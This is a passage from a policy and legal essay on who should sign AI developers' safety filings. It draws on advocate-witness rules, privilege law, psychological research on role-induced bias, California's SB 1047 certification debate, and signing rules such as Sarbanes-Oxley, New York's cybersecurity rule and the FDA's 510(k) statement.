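Hardly any of this applies to regulatory filings. Rule 3.7 covers advocacy "at a trial". The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 3.7 Lawyer as Witness* lists opinions under which a lawyer who will probably be a witness can keep representing the client until the trial begins. The Texas version, in the University of Houston Law Center's *Advocate*, is somewhat broader and covers any "adjudicatory proceeding", but that still means a dispute that somebody has to decide.

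Even at trial, Rule 3.7 stops the lawyer only from arguing the case, not from testifying, according to the ABA's *Understanding the Advocate-Witness Rule* (2016). A colleague from the same law firm can usually take over the argument, because splitting the roles between two people is unlikely to mislead the court. So the rule requires two people, but they can share an employer and its profits. This supports having a developer's engineer sign instead of its lawyer, but it doesn't support requiring a signatory from outside the company. The ABA's *Conclusion* (2016) to the same discussion even says that lawyers' and judges' discomfort with the dual role "probably is exaggerated".

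vLex's *Candor in Context* notes that lawyers' duty of candour extends beyond the courts to administrative and regulatory proceedings. But the ABA's rules treat an agency as a tribunal only when it acts like a court, for example by hearing both sides and issuing a binding decision. An official who receives a quarterly risk summary isn't acting like a court. ABA Rule 3.9 covers lawyers who appear before legislatures and agencies in other kinds of hearing. It carries over several trial duties but leaves out Rule 3.7, on lawyers as witnesses, and the ban on asserting personal knowledge. Its comments also exclude a client's compliance with generally applicable reporting requirements, such as filing a tax return, and an AI transparency report seems to be that kind of filing.

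A general counsel can therefore sign a developer's safety filing without breaking these rules. The counsel's main remaining duty is not to knowingly make a false statement of material fact. Lobbyists and policy executives who are not lawyers don't have even that professional duty, and no bar association can discipline them.

The separation also exists outside the courtroom. An American patent application involves no jury and usually no opponent, yet while the patent attorney writes the application and argues with the examiner, the inventor normally signs the oath or declaration about who invented the thing. Similarly, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires senior officers of public companies to certify their financial reports. Legislators evidently think the division can be useful without a trial, so some of its purposes may also apply to safety filings.

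### A filing with no jury and no opponent

The officials who read a safety filing are less likely than jurors to mistake an argument for evidence, especially if they have technical help of the kind New York has arranged. But lay readers such as customers, journalists and legislators also read transparency reports, and they may well take a company's interpretation for a measurement. A new signatory wouldn't solve that problem, because the statement that a model is "below the threshold" combines a count with a judgement, whoever signs it. Putting the results and the company's argument in separate parts of the document would help more.

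Fairness to the opponent is almost irrelevant when a company files, since nobody is on the other side, but partisanship matters no less. Courts can tolerate a partisan witness because the other side gets to ask questions, and *White Burgess* sets a low bar for experts partly for this reason. In the exception for testimony about legal services, the judge's own knowledge makes up for some of that questioning. A regulator reading about a hacking test has neither an opponent to ask the questions nor first-hand knowledge of the test.

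If the attorney general later sues, the company's witnesses will face cross-examination. That is enough if the purpose of the filing is to create liability. But if officials are supposed to learn from the filing whether a model is dangerous, they need the questioning earlier, because by the time of a lawsuit people will have been using the model for months.

If there is a lawsuit, a lawyer who signed the filing may be a necessary witness and have to leave the trial to a colleague. This gives the company itself a modest practical reason to choose a different signatory.

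A regulator could make up for the missing opponent by testing the model itself. But the federal rules also bar judges from testifying in trials they preside over. In its notes on that rule, the committee asks who would rule on objections and whether anyone could cross-examine the judge effectively. An agency that tested a model and then ruled on the developer's compliance would face similar questions, unless different people did the two jobs.

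### Confidential working papers

The argument from confidentiality applies well to regulatory filings because it depends on what investigators can see, not on who is in the courtroom. American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, as well as papers that lawyers prepare for litigation, but it does not protect the underlying facts. An investigator could therefore obtain the test logs no matter who signed the filing.

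Investigators might not be able to see the record of how the signatory got from the logs to the statement. Suppose a memo lists the runs the team left out and explains why, much as a tax memo might identify the "soft spots" in a return. If a lawyer wrote it as legal advice, the company may be able to withhold it. If an outside accountant wrote it during an audit, federal law recognises no accountant-client privilege that would keep it from investigators, and the Supreme Court refused to create an equivalent protection for auditors' papers. AI auditors who aren't accountants would have no obvious claim to better treatment.

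The protection for lawyers' papers has limits. The Justice Department's *Textron Inc. v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court, relied on *Arthur Young* in a dispute over a company's own tax papers. An appeals court had already ruled in 2009 that the company couldn't withhold them, because it had prepared them to support its financial statements rather than for litigation. By the same logic, papers that support a compulsory safety filing might get less protection than a developer hopes. Other courts have interpreted the protection more broadly, and a company can always choose to waive its privilege.

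Confidentiality also has a benefit, because engineers may be franker with a lawyer who can keep a secret than with a certifier who can't. The appeals court in *Arthur Young* had the same worry about auditors. The Supreme Court replied that an auditor who doesn't get enough information can't issue a clean opinion, and that responsible managers wouldn't risk a public warning to investors by holding back.

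That reply works only if the certifier can refuse to give a clean statement and readers notice the refusal. Nobody has this role in California or New York, and the Illinois auditor will come closest to it.

### Loyalty to the client

A good advocate chooses the most favourable wording that is still true. If the invented developer's testers spent one afternoon testing the model with basic tools, its lawyer might write that the model "remained well below the company's threshold in testing" and leave out how short the testing was. A court expects this from an advocate because the other side will bring up what the lawyer left out. The reader of a filing may never learn what was omitted, so this reason for separating the two roles applies fully to filings and is arguably stronger there than at trial.

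A lawyer's duties can also keep a mistake from being corrected. A lawyer who learns after publication that the team dropped several successful runs can advise the company to fix the report, and should refuse to repeat the claim. But the lawyer must generally keep the client's information confidential. The ABA's rules permit disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and a disputed success rate on a simulated network would rarely qualify. By contrast, an auditor in the *Arthur Young* sense owes a duty to the people who rely on the report.

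The loyalty argument is hard to confine to lawyers, because the evaluation lead is also on the developer's payroll and may own its shares. But the lawyer has a professional duty to take the developer's side, whereas the evaluation lead is only under pressure to do so. How much this difference matters depends on whether arguing for a side changes what people report, which psychologists have tested in experiments. If ordinary employment distorted reports as much as advocacy does, the loyalty argument would favour an outside certifier over anyone at the company.

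### Knowledge, and a possible division of the filing

The requirement of personal knowledge is a good reason not to have lawyers certify the count, the first of the five statements in the invented filing, but a much weaker reason for the other four. Nobody can observe that elicitation was adequate, so the law of evidence would treat that claim as expert opinion, and the certifier would need expertise and something like the duties of expert witnesses set out in *The Ikarian Reefer*. The claim that the company followed its framework resembles a corporation's answers to interrogatories under Rule 33, where one person collects what others know and swears to it.

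The knowledge argument does not always count against the lawyer, because a general counsel who was at the meeting may be a better witness on the threshold claim than the engineers.

Legislators could adapt Rule 33 by assigning a signer to each part of the filing. The person who directed the tests would sign the results and the description of how the team obtained them, and a qualified expert would sign the opinion on elicitation. An officer would sign for the company's conduct. Lawyers and policy staff could still draft and edit the filing, as lawyers do with sworn answers in litigation, but they would sign only the company's legal positions and objections, such as its reasons for redacting a passage.

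The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable does not belong in any of the sworn parts, because no witness could know it and it can't be fully settled by expertise. It is closer to a closing argument than to testimony, and an advocate could properly make it as long as the filing labelled it as the company's argument.

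## Does arguing for a side change what people report?

In most experiments, arguing for a side changes what people report. People randomly assigned to a side, sometimes for less than an hour, judge the evidence in its favour, even in private and even when accuracy would earn them money. Trained professionals do too, and just believing that one side has hired them can be enough, even if they haven't argued for it. Having an engineer sign instead of a lawyer would therefore probably remove only part of the bias.

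Economists have a reasonable case for using partisans, because two on opposing sides can find more evidence than one neutral investigator. But that case depends on an opponent who can check the claims, and developers' safety filings rarely have one.

### One case file, two readings

Much of the research uses the same lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants read the same 27 pages of case materials, and one plays the plaintiff while the other plays the defendant. Each guesses how much a real judge who read the same materials awarded (it was $30,560) and earns a small reward for coming close. They then have 30 minutes to settle, and legal fees increase with every five minutes that pass without a deal.

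*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a summary of the series of experiments, reports that plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as large as defendants'. In the earliest experiments, the pairs with the widest gaps were also the least likely to settle, but something else, such as stubbornness, might have caused both. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues therefore varied when people learned their role (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995). Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guess. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. The hypothesis, as Autor explains it to his students in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

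Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, replicated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs the original finding against the possibility of no effect, mostly favoured no effect. They still call the replication a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. That seems a little generous, and the size of the original effect is not reliable.

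People's predictions are stronger evidence of bias than settlement, which is only an indirect sign. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students at two leading American schools to roles in a mock Supreme Court argument in an insider-trading case. Of the 391 students whose data he used, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The students who played judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

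These students had no client, fee or financial stake in the outcome. A policy executive who has spent two years telling legislators that a company's models are safe has all the same reasons to misjudge the evidence, along with several others.

### Professionals

Law students may lack practice at setting a role aside. Real trials can't show whether experienced people do better, because each side looks for experts who already agree with it, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains.

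In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, deceiving them into believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. All of them scored the offenders on two well-researched risk assessment instruments. The experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had.

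The gap was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires a lot of personal judgement, than on a scale that mostly counts facts from an offender's record. In the invented AI filing, the count is like that scale, while the opinions on elicitation and the threshold are more like the checklist. So an engineer's loyalty to the company is more likely to change their opinion of what the count means than the count itself.

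Auditors also lean towards whoever hires them, though perhaps not by much. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms five problems that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

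The gap of eight percentage points is much smaller than Spamann's, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that training protects people. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. Their new firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The experiment only asked them to imagine a client, so they had no real client's business to lose.

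Evidence from lawyers' real cases is consistent with the pattern but doesn't prove it. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American attorneys to set a minimum goal for a case headed to trial and estimate their chance of achieving it. Overall, the attorneys were overconfident, and the more experienced ones were no better at estimating their chances. But as Spamann points out about studies of this kind, lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so they may have been optimistic before they took on the role.

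None of these experiments compares an advocate with an ordinary employee of the same organisation, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding who inside a developer should sign. Any evidence that advocacy biases people more than employment alone therefore has to come from how the bias works. The forensic experts and auditors shifted their judgements without arguing a case, which is a reason not to assume that the evaluation lead is neutral just because the job involves no lobbying.

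### Why sincere people are affected

Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people privately know the truth and shade it in public, which would make bias fairly easy to deal with. They put 112 people in groups of four: a buyer of a company, a seller, and an agent advising each. The agents first gave their clients openly partisan advice on the price. Each agent then wrote a confidential valuation for the researchers. The researchers told the agents to be as impartial as possible and offered them an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million.

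The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, also favored their own side, and how agents were paid made no detectable difference. Most agents admitted to some bias but badly underestimated it. Their estimates of how much their roles had shifted their valuations would explain a gap of about $1 million between the two groups, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million.

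In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet money that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. Like those bets, a signature on a filing shows that the signer is confident, but confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy.

Psychologists offer a few compatible explanations. A person who has argued for a conclusion can recall the arguments for it more easily than those against it. People also tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they have already said, to avoid feeling like hypocrites. And when the evidence is ambiguous, they may fit it into one coherent story. Spamann avoids the term "self-serving bias" because the effect persists after the role ends, when the person no longer has anything to gain.

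The explanation based on people's past statements suggests that advocates are at greater risk of misreporting than other employees. A lobbyist who has testified that the model can't attack a network has a public position to defend, unlike an engineer who has privately recorded 2 successes in 10. This is an inference, and Moore and colleagues concede that their agents may have wanted to look consistent without changing their minds. That distinction hardly matters to someone reading a filing, because the private report is wrong either way.

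They also concede that nobody in their experiments risked punishment for fraud, though a real certifier might. They doubt that the threat would be enough, because a penalty is distant and uncertain, while the displeasure of a client or manager is immediate and certain. Liability also mainly deters people who know they are misleading someone. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them, which they call "moral seduction".

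### Warnings, disclosure and listing weaknesses

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce this bias. In the last two semesters of Spamann's exercise, half the students saw a reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" rather than an advocate, and it had no detectable effect. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. Their roles biased them even though they were told to be fair and objective. In their own experiment, Engel and Glockner offered students €100 for correctly predicting a court's ruling, and that didn't reduce the bias either.

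Explaining the bias to people doesn't help much more. In an earlier version of the motorcycle experiment, participants who learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent their forensic experts the scores so that the experts could compare themselves with others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still didn't see the problem in their own work.

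Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves the reader to work out how much to discount the findings. A regulator who knows that a developer's head of evaluations owns shares in the company still can't tell whether the true success rate is 20% or 40%. Daylian Cain wrote a dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure, and one worry in this literature is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned their audience. Illinois will require auditors' conflicts to be disclosed, which is better than hiding them but won't correct the findings.

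Making people write down the weaknesses in their own case has worked as a remedy in some experiments. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried this with 49 pairs of business students. Without the exercise, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap fell to $4,676 and 4% of pairs failed to settle.

Later results are mixed. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested 468 students from twelve law schools. Listing weaknesses reduced the students' bias when they predicted what a judge would do, but not when they judged what settlement would be fair. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that a similar exercise failed with practising lawyers, perhaps because people resist it when they have more invested in the case.

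A safety filing could still use the idea with little extra work. Whoever signs the opinion on elicitation could be required to list reasons the model might do better than the test suggests, such as a short testing period or missing tools. Even if this didn't change the signer's mind, it would give the regulator questions to ask.

The timing in the 1995 experiment suggests another safeguard. If bias enters mainly while people read the evidence, the evaluation team should write down its interpretation before it learns what the company wants to announce. A reviewer should also form a view from the logs before reading the lawyers' draft.

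### When two partisans beat one neutral

Courts rely on partisans despite all this, and economists have explained why that can be sensible. The best-known model, in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), concerns effort rather than honesty. Someone has to find the evidence, and the person who needs it can't see how hard they looked.

Suppose a regulator will keep its current rules for a model unless new evidence justifies changing them. There may be evidence that the model is more dangerous than it seems, and separate evidence that it is safer. Searching for either kind costs $1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If only the search for evidence of danger succeeds, the regulator tightens the rules. If only the search for evidence of safety succeeds, it loosens them. If both searches fail, or both succeed and the findings cancel out, the rules stay as they are. The regulator can base pay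 for searching only on its final decision.

The regulator could hire one neutral investigator and pay a bonus whenever the decision changes. A bonus for leaving the rules alone would reward somebody who never looked. With one search, the decision changes 40% of the time. With two, it changes 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the second finding sometimes cancels the first. The second search adds only eight percentage points to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 to justify $1,000 of work. On average, the regulator pays $6,000 for $2,000 worth of searching. An investigator who found both kinds of evidence would also be tempted to hide one of them.

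Alternatively, the regulator could hire two advocates, one for tightening the rules and one for loosening them, and pay each only if their side wins. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time, when their own search succeeds and the other's fails (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of about $4,170 therefore covers the $1,000 cost of searching, and the regulator gets both searches for about $2,000 on average. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to do both searches, but the advocates would still do theirs.

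The result depends partly on basing pay on the decision rather than the evidence. But *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same tradition, also lets pay depend on the information supplied, and it still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. The model leaves out professional pride, which leads many salaried engineers to look for bad news without a bonus.

In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied what a reader can learn from interested parties who may withhold facts but can't forge them. A sceptical reader can learn a lot, even from one party. Suppose the invented developer tested its network attack twice, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts with basic tools and 7 of 10 with better ones, and wants to publish only the first result. If readers know about the second test, they will assume the missing result is bad, so the developer gains nothing by hiding it. Otherwise,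 they will believe the 20% success rate.

A less sophisticated reader can still learn about a result the developer left out if a rival publishes it. The rival needs access to the evidence and something to gain from contradicting the developer, and the reader has to be able to tell that the evidence is real. Without such a rival, the reader sees only the results the developer chose to report.

### Who could contradict a developer?

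Several groups have either the access or the motive, but few have both.

Competing developers have the expertise and might want to embarrass a rival, but they can usually test only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on. They also publish similar claims about their own models and may not want to start a dispute over test quality. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some safeguards relaxed and published what they found. This shows that rivals can test each other's models, at least when both agree to it.

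Academics and campaign groups may be eager to find mistakes, but they have to wait for the public release. Outside evaluators whom the developer invites in earlier can see much more, but they may want to be invited back. The developer can also pick evaluators whose methods tend to produce low scores. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) describes a similar problem in court, where a party chooses an expert because their fringe views suit its case. Such selection can mislead a regulator even if every evaluator is sincere.

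Employees know the most, but their salaries and shares give them reasons to keep quiet about a merely doubtful test, even though the state laws protect whistleblowers. The attorney general has a motive to contradict the company, but a lawsuit would probably come too late to inform the regulator.

Most potential rivals can't read the confidential summaries that California requires. The European Union comes closer to meeting the conditions, because its AI Office sees some of the raw evidence and can demand more, but it has no one whose job is to argue that the developer's result is too low. A legislature that wanted the benefits of advocacy could create that job, with a right to see the logs and rerun the tests. If it just let the developer's advocates certify the results, it would get the drawbacks of partisanship without those benefits.

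### When an outsider gets a different number

Direct comparisons between developers' and outsiders' results are hard to interpret. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the benchmark, tested the version OpenAI released the following April and found that it solved about 10%.

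Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing power per question, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems. The released o3 also differed from the model OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores could be accurate, so the case isn't evidence that anyone's role biased their judgement. It does show how much a result can depend on choices that a one-line summary leaves out.

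FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than danger. A developer wants a high score when advertising its model's abilities, but usually a low one in a safety filing. It could spend heavily on elicitation for the advertised results and very little for the filing, and report both numbers truthfully. A regulator could check for this by asking the developer to describe the tools and computing power behind its best advertised results and to explain any weaker set-up in its safety tests.

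To isolate the effect of the tester's role, researchers would have to run an experiment on AI evaluators like the one Murrie and colleagues ran in forensic psychology. They would give all the evaluators the same model, tools and logs, but let some believe that the developer had hired them and others that a critic had. The two groups would probably report the same counts but might disagree about whether the elicitation was good enough.

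## Who inside the company should sign?

No single person inside a frontier developer is well placed to sign for a whole safety filing. The head of evaluations knows the tests best but usually can't stop a release, while the chief executive, who can, knows the tests mostly from summaries. Rules in finance, cybersecurity and medicine deal with similar problems by requiring two signatures, or by letting the person who knows most withhold approval.

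California nearly required an officer's signature in 2024 with SB 1047. Opponents were mostly wrong that the bill would send people to prison for honest mistakes, although California's perjury law is strict with people who swear to things they haven't checked. There is little good evidence that signing makes people more truthful. The better reasons to require a signature are that it can prompt an executive to ask questions and that the regulator will know whom to question later.

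### Six possible signers

The table describes a typical company, though job titles and powers vary a lot between developers.

| Signer | Knowledge of the tests | Power to stop a release | Main source of pressure | Able to bear liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Summaries from others | Yes, subject to the board | Investors, rivals, own shares | Yes |
| Chief technology officer | Some, depending on the company | Often | Has to deliver the model | Yes |
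| Head of evaluations | Firsthand | Can usually only object | Managers who set pay and promotion | Hardly |
| Safety officer with protected status | Good, given access and staff | Depends on the law or the board | Weaker, if the protection is real | Partly |
| General counsel | Firsthand only on some decisions | Can usually only advise | Duty to take the company's side | Yes, and could lose a law licence |
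| Head of policy | Summaries from others | No | Job is to persuade officials | Hardly |

The chief executive is the natural person to sign the last statement in the hypothetical filing, that the remaining risk is acceptable, because the chief executive or the board decides whether to accept that risk. If the chief executive also signed the count, the signature would show only that they saw no reason to doubt what someone had reported.

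A chief technology officer may be able to read the logs and spot a weak test. But at many companies this officer is also responsible for building the model on schedule, and so would be vouching for their own work. Nobody expects a first-party declaration to be independent, so this doesn't rule the officer out, but it is a reason to want a second signature.

The head of evaluations knows about the crashed eleventh run, but usually can't delay a launch or order more computing power for a better test. The law could change that by requiring this person's signature before a developer can release a model, so that refusing to sign would stop the release. The company would then have a strong reason to pressure the head of evaluations to sign, or to replace them a week before launch with someone more willing.

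A safety officer with protected status could sign. The data protection officer in European law is a precedent. That officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job. An AI safety officer could have the same protection, along with a fixed term and pay that doesn't depend on launches. But data protection officers only monitor and advise, and a rule against dismissal doesn't stop colleagues from leaving someone out of meetings. Without access to the logs and staff who can rerun a test, a safety officer would have to rely on a summary, like other executives.

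The general counsel is a poor choice to sign test results because their roles conflict. The head of policy has the weakest claim of the six because they have no direct knowledge of the tests and no power over the release.

A fine that a senior executive could pay from savings might ruin an engineer. Companies also commonly insure their officers and cover their legal costs, so the company or its insurer can end up paying an executive's civil penalty. An executive cannot pass on a prison sentence, which is one reason criminal penalties appeal to legislators and alarm executives.

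### California's attempt to require a signature

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, analyses the March draft of a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Under the draft, before training a very large model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that ruled this out had to certify its decision under penalty of perjury and explain its basis. A developer that couldn't rule it out had to take precautions, and its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a certificate of compliance each year.

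Some startups objected to swearing to a model's abilities before training it. Chris Lengerich, founder of Context Fund, thought this was impossible, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. He had a point, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But under the draft bill, a developer that wrongly cleared a model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

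The June draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closer to requiring sworn test results than any current state law. It would have required the developer to test the model after training and certify, under penalty of perjury, "the specific methodology and results" of those tests. The senior officer's annual certificate would also have been under penalty of perjury. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing the early exemption, and with it the oath about an untrained model, but keeping the annual certificate.

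Wiener dropped perjury on 15 August, in changes that some people thought weakened the bill but made it likelier to pass, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that "certifications" became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general instead of a new state agency. (Nathan Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.) The signature survived. In the *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed at the end of August, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign a statement containing at least:

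- an assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, with the outcome of the developer's own pre-release assessment;
- an assessment of the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms;
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed, the testing that supported the statement and contact details for any third parties they relied on.

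The third item is the most useful part of the bill for anyone drafting a signature rule. The officer behind the invented filing would have had to write either "I read the logs of all ten runs" or something like "I read a two-page summary and spoke to the head of evaluations". The bill didn't say how much checking was enough, but a regulator could have seen at once how far to rely on the signature. Few executives would want to tell an attorney general that they had checked nothing.

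The developer also had to keep records of its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. An investigator could have compared the officer's account with those records.

The bill's timing was weaker because the first statement was due within 30 days after release, so an officer's refusal to sign would not by itself have kept a model off the market. Its main civil penalty applied only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, and for a first violation it was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill set no separate penalty for the officer who signed, so anyone who lied would have faced existing law on false documents.

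Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected to which models it covered, not to the officer's signature. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). SB 53 still left out the officer's signature the next year. Illinois did revive the vetoed bill's requirement for the lead auditor's signature, almost word for word.

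### Would an honest mistake have meant prison?

A letter organised by Y Combinator, a startup investor, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. An industry group added that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, in which a hacker with poor English asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball thought the chatbot's developer might face a perjury investigation.

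Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about a model's performance. The standard instruction for Californian juries, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), supports him. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant wilfully stated something material as true while knowing it was false, and intended to declare falsely. A defendant who believed the statement was true is not guilty, even if mistaken. The developer in Ball's example would be safe from a perjury conviction unless it had lied in its certificate.

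Suppose the chief technology officer of the invented company had signed a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and fell below the threshold. If the officer had read the logs and believed the statement, a later result of 7 in 10 with better tools would not make signing it a crime. Signing it probably would be a crime if the officer knew that the team had left out several successful runs.

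Under section 125 of the California Penal Code (*Perjury And Subornation Of Perjury*, 2009), an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true counts the same as a statement they know is false. Wiener didn't mention this rule in his letter. An officer who sincerely relied on the engineers' report could still argue honest belief, but one who signed without reading anything and had no view either way would be in a worse position. It isn't obvious where a court would draw the line between them. An officer could mostly avoid the problem by writing "the evaluation team reported to me that" before the number.

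This rule makes an oath more demanding than its supporters admit, but sensibly so. It would punish an officer for claiming knowledge they lacked, not for failing to predict what a hacker might do. The jury instruction also lets jurors treat an attempt to correct a statement as evidence of innocent intent, so an officer who later found the missing runs would have good reason to report them quickly.

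The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument in a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The firm accepted that he was generally right about purposeful conduct. But officers signing the certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of harms a model might reasonably cause, and how likely the safety protocol was to fail. The firm argued that nobody can be precise about these things and that officers would fear prosecution for leaving out some dire but remote possibility. The officers' lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of, and the state would learn very little from the list.

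The fear of conviction seems exaggerated, because an honestly held opinion is not perjury. The prediction about lawyers is more convincing. A regulator learns less from an unordered list of forty risks than from the three that worried the testers. The drafts mistakenly put forecasts under the same oath as facts, such as the number of runs and the hours spent on the test.

Perjury law suits statements of fact better than judgments, partly because prosecutors can't prove a statement false with one witness's testimony alone. They need other evidence, and test logs could supply it if an officer misreported a count. It would be much harder to prove that an officer who vouched for the elicitation privately thought it was poor.

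Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It suggests that replacing the threat of perjury charges with civil liability might have made little difference. That is plausible, though even a rarely used penalty can make a careful person read a document before signing it.

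### Four signatures in other industries

The most familiar signing requirement applies to American public companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 (U.S. Code, 2010) requires the principal executive and financial officers to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission.

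Letting officers certify results "based on the officer's knowledge" could reward an officer for knowing very little. Congress partly addressed this problem by making the same officers responsible for internal controls. The U.S. Code requires them to certify that they have designed those controls to ensure that others in the company make material information known to them. Under a similar rule for AI, an officer who never heard about the dropped runs would have to explain why the company had no procedure for reporting them.

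Section 906 adds a separate certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For a wilful false certification, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

Neither section requires anyone below the top officers to sign, but many companies also ask the heads of divisions and finance teams to sign internal statements about their own parts of the accounts. The top officers rely on these statements, a practice called sub-certification. A developer could do the same with its evaluations. The engineer who ran the network attack would sign for the logs, the head of evaluations for the summary and the description of the set-up, and the chief technology officer for the filing. A regulator who later doubted the number could use the signatures to trace it back to the test.

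New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500.17, requires the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer to sign the same document. This combines the executive's authority with the security officer's expertise, and makes it harder for either to claim later that the other was responsible. The company must have enough data and documents to support what they sign, and must keep them for five years.

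The rule also provides a second form for companies that did not materially comply. On it, they name the provisions they missed, describe how far they fell short and give a timetable for fixing the problem. Without this option, an officer whose company fell short could only refuse to sign or exaggerate its compliance. An AI developer could use a similar form to admit, for example, that it ran out of time to test a model with better tools. New York's Department of Financial Services enforces this rule, and its new AI office will receive filings under the RAISE Act, so the agency that would run such a system already has a working example.

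The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a shorter statement in the "510(k)" notification that a company usually submits before selling a medical device similar to one already on the market. Someone responsible at the company, not an outside consultant, must state that, to the best of their knowledge, they believe all the data in the notification are "truthful and accurate and that no material fact has been omitted". In an AI filing, the last part of that statement would be false if the developer reported a weak test accurately but left out a stronger one.

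A one-sentence certification is enough for the FDA because its reviewers examine the evidence and can ask for more before the device goes on sale. California's transparency reports get no such review, so the same sentence would be a weaker safeguard there.

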